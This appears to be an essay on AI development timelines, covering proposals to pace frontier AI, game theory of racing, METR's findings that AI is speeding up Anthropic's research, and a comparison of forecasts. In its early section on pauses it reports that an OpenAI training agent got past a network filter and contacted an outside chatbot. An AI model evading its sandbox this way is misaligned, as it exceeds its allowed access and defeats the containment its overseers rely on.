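By autumn 2026, companies were making such decisions. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that his company would accept evaluators too.

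Evaluators alone do not slow anything down, but they could make a later agreement easier to keep by giving each company some assurance that the other was not secretly training a larger model. Amodei's proposal is weakest in its other two steps, which require partners. Anthropic can admit an inspector on its own, but if it slows down alone, it loses its lead.

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company described a two-week pause in training its latest models for deployment, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned training run. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever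 they had access to tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

Byrnes expected delay to be harder in the endgame, when many powerful actors would think a sprint to AGI was feasible. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work despite competitive pressure, at least for a few weeks and after its own systems have escaped its controls, but not that it would stop for a year or because of a danger nobody had yet seen.

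The pauses also restricted different things. A limit on the size of training runs is meant to limit what future models can do. OpenAI's September pause limited what its existing models could reach, so it closely matched the incident that caused it. Such a pause may do little to slow research that does not involve giving models tools. It also has a natural end, when the company can contain its agents, whereas a pause for a fixed number of months can expire with the problem unsolved.

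President Donald Trump opposed any general slowdown and promised at the end of September never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, citing Meta's own decision to hold back a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

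Zuckerberg's example partly supports him. If a model mainly endangers the company's customers or reputation, the company has good reasons of its own to delay launching it. Those reasons are weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people, or when the danger comes from using the model inside the company to build the next one, which delaying a launch does not prevent.

Trump's position is a greater obstacle for anyone who agrees with *We Should Slow Down* that there is "no mechanism to 'slow down' except government". The post argues that everyone loses whether or not AI is as transformative as the companies expect. If it is, they are rushing into it, and if it is not, their spending could end in a recession. The post adds that capitalist countries have faced similar problems many times over two centuries, but that the government will have to act faster this time. Pressing the laboratories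 and California for a slowdown, as Jurkovic advises, is one way around an unwilling president. Häggström went much further in November when he called for the emergency brakes.

### Whether talk of an endgame feeds a race

Coxon objected to researchers who go along with the race because "it's happening anyway", and to a company that races because it trusts nobody else to be careful. Each company can reason this way about the others.

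Katja Grace examined this reasoning in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022) with a series of simple games. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building whatever the other does. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and both players lose 10, plus the cost of building. The average results for the first player are:

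| | The other builds | The other does not build |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −6 | −1 |
| First player does not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best choice is now to do whatever the other does. If both hold back, each gets 0. If each expects the other to build, both build and each gets −6.

The kind of game depends on the chance of destruction. With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance is below 45%, copy the other player if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%. Grace warns that the payoffs are made up, and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of research. If the loss from destruction is 100 instead of 10, while the loss from the other player winning is still 10, the lower threshold falls to about 8% and the upper one stays at 90%. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten would then be in the middle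 range, where the right decision depends on what the competitor will do.

"It's happening anyway" is a claim about that. In the middle range, believing it can make it true, because a company that thinks its competitor will never stop has a reason to build, and by building it confirms the competitor's same belief about it. Talk of an endgame can feed a race if people take it to mean that all the players have already committed themselves. But the word need not imply this, since Häggström also believes that the decisive period has arrived and sees that as a reason to stop.

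There is little evidence that the vocabulary itself changes what companies do. Competition, investors and the hope of enormous profits would push them to build quickly even if their staff had never heard of an endgame. The belief that competitors will not stop matters more than the vocabulary, and people can test whether it is true.

Developers reply that they do intend to slow down at the most important moments. Altman wrote in 2023 that coordination "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important", perhaps to give society time to adapt even if technical alignment does not require it. He added that safety and capabilities often have to advance together. On this view, a careful company needs to be among the leaders to study the most dangerous systems and to have a say in when everyone stops.

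Grace doubts that leading the race is enough, because a careful company that wins without knowing how to align its system has gained very little. She also notes that a company's safety research can help its competitors, which may do more good than slightly improving its own chance of winning. Her argument is weaker if competitors would ignore the research or lacked the resources to apply it.

A promise to slow down later is also hard to distinguish from an excuse for racing now. A conditional offer would be more informative. A company could publish exactly what work it would stop, name the competitors that would also have to stop, and let the evaluators Amodei proposes check that it had stopped. In Grace's middle range, a company loses little by making such an offer, because it has to stop only if the others do. Competitors that refuse inspection, or that nobody thought to include, would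 remain a problem. Two American companies could verify each other's pause and still have no way of knowing what a laboratory in another country was training.

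## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

A company that promises to slow down when it matters most has to be able to recognize that time. The sign people watch most closely is AI speeding up AI research. Crunch time, as Cotra uses the term, begins when AI can speed up that research dramatically, and recursive self-improvement consists of AI doing more and more of it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

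For years, outsiders had little information beyond released models and the companies' own statements. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Its findings are the best evidence so far about when a decisive period might begin, but they provide little evidence about whether outsiders could influence it.

### One worker, one company and full automation

Published figures for the speed-up differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast.

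Both figures could be right. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes about 54 days, which is 1.85 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would only go twice as fast.

*My picture of the present in AI* describes the same effect for AI development as a whole, estimating that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because better algorithms require computing power for experiments as well as engineering, and because they account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. Larger training runs and more data account for the rest. For example, if faster engineering makes algorithms improve 25% faster, and algorithms account for 70% of progress, overall progress speeds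 up by 17.5%.

The twelvefold figure is also very weak evidence about individual productivity. It comes from interviews and informal Slack polls in which people had to imagine doing their current jobs without a tool they use all day. A researcher who now makes ten charts instead of one might call herself ten times as productive, even if nine of them have little value. A few months earlier, when employees were using Claude Mythos 5, they reported a gain about half as large. The increase suggests that they find the newer model much more useful, but not that their research is going twice as fast.

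Experiments also have problems. In August 2025, METR began a new study of how AI affects software developers' productivity. In February 2026, it reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part. They did not want to work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence makes the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered.

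Full automation, meaning that a company no longer needs human researchers, is different from faster progress. A company could double its rate of progress long before that, with a person still in charge of every project. It could also automate everything and speed up only a little, if all its AI researchers had to wait for the same scarce chips.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models improve, distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can reach the policy's threshold for automated research in either of two ways. It could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" a doubling of its rate of progress, which the policy defines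 as making two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate in one year. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

Another common figure is the share of research that AI carries out. Rodriguez reports that early in 2026 Claude was doing almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, and that by August it was doing about a quarter, under human supervision. This figure does not measure speed either. If the quarter consists mostly of easy tasks that weren't slowing anyone down, handing them to Claude will barely affect the company's progress.

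### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

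In findings published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was uncertain and that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score, so people can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and found that since October 2025 they had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR therefore describes the past year as containing roughly two years of progress at the old rate.

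The confidence interval accounts for how far individual models' scores scatter around the trend, but not for the possibility that METR chose the wrong method. METR therefore repeated the analysis with different statistical techniques, benchmarks and sets of models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, although Rodriguez says almost all were around 2.

The plot included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. If he is right, the public could not have detected the acceleration from public models alone.

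All these scores come from tasks with clear right answers, such as coding problems with tests, and METR is uncertain how well they reflect broader, messier work. METR also warns that the scores can understate progress. According to Rodriguez, METR says that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not begun rising much faster, even though AI is now solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning that models already answer nearly every question correctly and have little room to show further improvement.

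### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it was already doing so before October 2025. More staff, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that these factors cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this figure substantially uncertain.

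If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI is responsible for 40% of current progress, not 80%. Without AI, the company would be moving at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies its speed by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. At the cautious end, if the rate is only 1.3 times the old one and AI supplied 60% of the increase, AI multiplies the speed by about 1.16. That is within the range that *My picture of the present in AI* gives.

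METR could publish little of the evidence for its guess. In interviews, researchers described large gains from AI, and one told METR that colleagues were finding very promising ideas just by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. The timing also fits, since the acceleration seems to have begun in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own.

But the timing is weaker evidence for AI's role because METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic has said something similar about Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the earlier trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also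 the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public. If the acceleration began mainly for other reasons, the case for AI's role depends on what kept it going in 2026.

AI mostly contributes as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. Anthropic similarly wrote in June that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

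METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a lack of data, computing power or new algorithmic ideas. It found no evidence of a significant one. It has little confidence in this result because its view of the obstacles changed several times over eleven weeks as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic redacted

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is a redacted version of a report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence affected, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Even the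 complete report might not settle how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Bot Mutiny lists other facts METR disclosed about the process. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Cotra's plan depends heavily on that division, and METR had not yet reached any conclusion about it. A METR team member received a job offer from Anthropic during their discussions and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

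Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

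The second reason is a serious one for anyone who wants the period to come later. But both reasons would justify the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which one led to any particular redaction. One way to find out would be to show the evidence to people who have no commercial use for it. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Anthropic's own threshold

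In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. It stated that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2", which would put the company below the threshold in its policy. METR also saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but it didn't show how close the figure was to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

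The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who now works at METR but was not on the review team, read the review and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

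On 2 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for its new model, Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

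A company has legal reasons to warn investors about every risk it can think of, so vague warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence. This statement is better evidence because it was specific and applied the company's own definition. However, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it was still "evaluating the implications". McCandlish had promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks, and outsiders will need such a report to judge the forecast.

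The prospectus also shows how hard it is to recognise such a period early enough. Anthropic said that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time test scores show a faster trend, the research that produced the tested models is already finished. In its first filing, in October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the version of 2 November, it added that this had already happened. People outside the company have less data, so they will probably notice even later.

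### Replies to METR

Rodriguez considers Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that scores are rising only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. If 5 of those 19 points came from a one-off jump, the underlying rate is 14 points a year.

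This is compatible with METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster than before. A company can increase its computing power at a steady average rate but spend it on one very large run every two years. Progress measured over a short period will then look too fast if the period includes such a run and too slow if it does not. METR's faster trend covers only about a year, so one large run makes a big difference to it.

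Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores are not the main reason METR reached its conclusion, just the part of the evidence that Anthropic did not redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to the claim that METR made a mistake, but readers still can't check the conclusion, because they can examine Ord's argument but not the redacted evidence.

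METR also arrived at a figure of 1.4 by including models from every developer in the analysis. It offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they should have, in which case the company's recent progress is partly catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The economist Karthik Tadepalli ran a test with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but said he came away convinced.

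The choice of benchmarks could also affect an index's results. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that Claude models do better on software benchmarks than their general scores would suggest, and worse on mathematics. An index with more software tests would therefore give Claude higher scores. Because software engineering is a large part of AI research, a general index could understate how much a new Claude model helps build the next one.

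Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward because of METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong. His reaction is not separate evidence that METR is correct, though he may have been right to change his mind.

### Earlier evidence of slower change

Much of the evidence against a large speed-up is older than METR's report. On 8 May 2026, METR published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critical review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. The review covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty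 of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

That criticism also applies to the twelvefold figure from November, because it too comes from staff describing their own productivity. METR's other criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR concluded that such acceleration was probably happening.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July paper by Kirgis and colleagues, tested whether agents could manage a research project on their own. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the questions behind unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but the results are consistent with Anthropic's own account of what Claude does well and badly, and with METR's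 finding that people still direct most of the research. An assistant that does the engineering can greatly speed up a good researcher even if it would waste months when left alone.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued from OpenAI's data that its newer models had not improved on real research tasks. This is a more serious challenge to METR's conclusion, because AI that gets no better at research should not keep speeding it up. But Naam was looking at a different company, and two of the internal models in METR's plot had not finished training by the end of August. Models could also become more helpful to researchers by getting cheaper or more reliable at small jobs, even if they still couldn't complete a larger research task.

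Epoch's public index had stayed close to its trend. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch had put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. If the whole industry had doubled its speed, the score should have risen by about 30 points in those 13 months rather than 17.

At least three explanations could reconcile this with METR's result. Anthropic may have been catching up with the leaders, which would raise its own rate of progress without raising the highest score by as much. Companies may be keeping their best models private for longer than they used to, so a public index would miss the latest progress. Or the speedup may be smaller than METR thinks. The public index cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that whatever happened at Anthropic had not yet doubled the pace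 of progress in released models across the industry.

### Task length as a measure

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR published a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The earlier version had shown horizons doubling about every seven months. With the new tasks, METR found that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* argued that this pace was consistent with short timelines. It expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to shift more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

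The time horizon can no longer settle that question for the best models. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. If a model completes nearly everything in the test, METR learns that its horizon is long, but not whether it is 20 hours or 200. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but each takes days or weeks to test on people, and a model might be able to complete most of them soon after they are ready.

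The earlier time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when AI could do far less of the research than it can now. Progress can therefore speed up for other reasons, such as new training methods. Faster growth is not in itself a sign of recursive self-improvement, so METR's separate judgement about the cause matters as much in its November report as its measurement of the rate.

### How long the next doublings would take

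In Cotra's extrapolation, described in the introduction, each further doubling of the rate of progress requires as much progress as 12 months produced at the original rate. The next doublings therefore take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the whole series adds up to 12 months.

Rodriguez describes two years' worth of progress taking one year, then six months, three months and six weeks. These are the times needed to make a fixed amount of progress at each speed, whereas Cotra's similar numbers are the times until the speed doubles again.

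The result depends on how much progress each doubling requires. Let the next one require 12 months' worth, and let every doubling after that require *k* times as much as the one before. The second then takes 12*k* months' worth at four times the old rate, or 3*k* months. The third takes 1.5*k*² months. Each doubling lasts *k*/2 times as long as the last, so the total is

6 + 3*k* + 1.5*k*² + ... = 6 / (1 − *k*/2) months

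provided that *k* is below 2. At 2 or above, the terms do not shrink and the series has no finite sum.

| *k* | Next three doublings, in months | Time to reach 16 times the old rate | Total for all later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 1.5, 0.4 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1 | 6, 3, 1.5 | 10.5 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.5, 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 6, 6, 6 | 18 months | No finite date |
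| 2.5 | 6, 7.5, 9.4 | 23 months | No finite date |

In the introduction's example with a year for every doubling, the factor of 2 also applies to the next doubling. This multiplies every duration in the table by *k* but leaves the dividing line at 2.

The dividing line matters less than the last column suggests, because no real process reaches infinite speed. How far AI gets before it runs into a limit matters more. With *k* at 1.5, a company reaches 16 times the old rate in 14 months, and with *k* at 2.5 it takes 23. Either would be a drastic change, though the nine-month difference could matter a great deal to people negotiating a treaty. Even if *k* is above 2, research could still speed up drastically within two years.

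The starting point makes at least as much difference. Suppose Ord is right that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, and that all of the increase comes from AI. Because 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2, a doubling takes about 24 months of progress at the old rate, rather than 12. At 1.4 times that rate, the next doubling takes 17 months. With *k* at 1, the series adds up to about 34 months, almost three times as long as Cotra's. If part of the increase comes from other causes, the total is even longer, because only AI's contribution feeds back into faster research.

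The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant until a doubling is complete and then jumps. If the rate rises smoothly instead, a *k* of 1 gives a total of a little under nine months rather than 12. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Very little is known about *k*. Estimating it requires comparing at least two doublings, and METR has evidence of only one. The July figure of 1.97 and the October figure of 1.9 do not show that acceleration has stopped, because they come from different calculations and the uncertainty in each is much larger than the gap between them.

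There are two reasons to expect *k* to be high. Ideas tend to get harder to find, and as AI does more of the thinking, progress will depend increasingly on computing power for experiments, which a company cannot double just by running a better model. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR on a new paper about whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, which in this model would require *k* to be below 2. Cunningham and others concluded in September that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough. This is consistent with METR's November report, because AI can double the rate of progress once without setting off further doublings.

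Other considerations favour a low *k*, at least for a while. Removing the last human steps from a process can speed it up far more than removing the first ones did. If AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes 10 times as fast. Automating half of the remaining work makes it 20 times as fast. METR has seen no strong diminishing returns so far, which is weak evidence for a low *k*. *k* could also start low as AI takes over the remaining human work, then rise as experiments run short of chips.

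Cotra's simplest case can be tested fairly soon. If *k* is 1 and the rate of improvement doubled by October 2026, Anthropic should be improving its models about four times as fast as the old rate by April 2027, and eight times as fast by July. METR's method is precise enough to distinguish a fourfold rate from a twofold one, but the change would show up in the scores only after several models had been trained at the new speed. If the rate in the summer of 2027 is still close to twice the old one, either the next doubling needs much more progress than the last one did, or most of the first doubling came from something other than AI. Outsiders can run this test only if Anthropic lets METR back in or publishes the scores of unreleased models.

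## Forecasts of the date and how earlier ones fared

The AI Futures Project did not wait for that test before changing its forecast on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They use the term for AI so capable that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones working without AI.

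### The current forecasts

Other forecasts range from the next twelve months to the next century. Häggström quotes one of the earliest, Shlegeris's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a company may set a target it expects to miss.

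Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the views of a panel of experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who joins. AI Impacts surveyed AI academics in 2023, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) quotes their median forecasts.

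| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Condition | Made before or after METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | After |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | After |
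| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 33% within a year, over 50% within three | None stated | After |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated | After |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | None stated | Before |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None stated | Before |
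| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None stated | Before |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | It arrives before 2100 | Before |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science | Before |
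| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | Median 2116 | No major disruption to science | Before |

The two AI Impacts medians come from the same survey but are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether researchers asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in what year it would reach a given probability. Much of the 69-year gap therefore reflects how people respond to questions rather than what they believe about AI.

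The two Metaculus dates also differ mostly because they use different definitions. A "weakly general" system only has to pass tests on a computer, while the "first general" system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car.

AI Futures and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts have a real disagreement about AI. Differences in definition and timing can't explain the gap between their forecasts. AI that matches the top experts at virtually every cognitive task would also meet the institute's standard, or come very close, yet AI Futures gives such AI roughly even odds of arriving more than twenty years before the institute's median date. The METR report was published between the two forecasts, but AI Futures' dates were already far earlier than the institute's in the spring. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating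 progress.

These forecasts also depend on conditions that may not hold. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. Allowing for a slowdown would also make AI Futures' forecast later. If a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 has a 70% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

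None of the forecasts in the table gives a date for the "point of no return", when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, though that date matters most for crunch time. Mowshowitz distinguishes it from the date when AI reaches some capability. The point of no return might come months or years after a Superhuman AI Researcher is developed.

### From METR's figures to 2027

From METR's doubled rate of progress, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Their figure follows if the causes of a speed-up multiply one another:

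AI's factor = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

other causes = 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15

Together they make 2. The previous section's method, which divides 2 by the 1.2 that would remain without AI, gives 1.67, so the choice of method hardly matters. METR's uncertainty matters more, because its range of 1.3 to 3 gives AI a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 with the same 80% share.

The group then compared this with its *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI does not speed up overall progress by 1.7 times until around April 2027. It found that reality was five months ahead of the scenario.

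Yet in August the same forecasters had judged that the world was moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Both statements can be true, because the August figure averages many measures, including benchmark scores and revenue, while the November one covers only AI's contribution to research. The scenario's prediction for that contribution had been one of its least accurate. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the group's February grading put it at just 17% of the predicted level. If it was that far behind in February and five months ahead in November, either something changed very quickly or at least one of the estimates was poor.

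Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn a speed-up into a date. The simplest is a straight-line extrapolation of recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run. This gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs, even if AI speeds up research no further. Extrapolating the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, while extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out gives late 2027.

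They also ran their full simulation, the AI Futures Model, many times with different assumptions and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median of these runs reached a Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

The filtering has a weakness. Even with the assumptions of Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, fewer than 4% of the runs had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Someone who trusted the model would start with odds of 1 to 24 against such a speed-up. To reach even odds, they would need evidence 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not. METR's report, with its wide range and redacted evidence, may not be that strong. The group concluded instead that the model was wrong and began looking for the faulty assumption. That is reasonable,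 but it gives readers less reason to rely on the model's next predictions.

Nearly all of the methods also depend on METR's findings or on Anthropic's own figures. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, although many of its employees use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If heavy use of AI has barely raised OpenAI's rate, the 1.7 figure may be too high or may apply only to Anthropic.

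### One group's revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions and publishes its reasons. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the start of an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He still thought 2027 was the most likely year. His co-authors had later medians, and one described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

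In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before fully automating it. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who said that many others had also moved their dates back as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. Eleven months later, METR found the kind of early speed-up that the group had discounted.

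The forecast dates moved earlier three times in 2026. Two of the revisions concern the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

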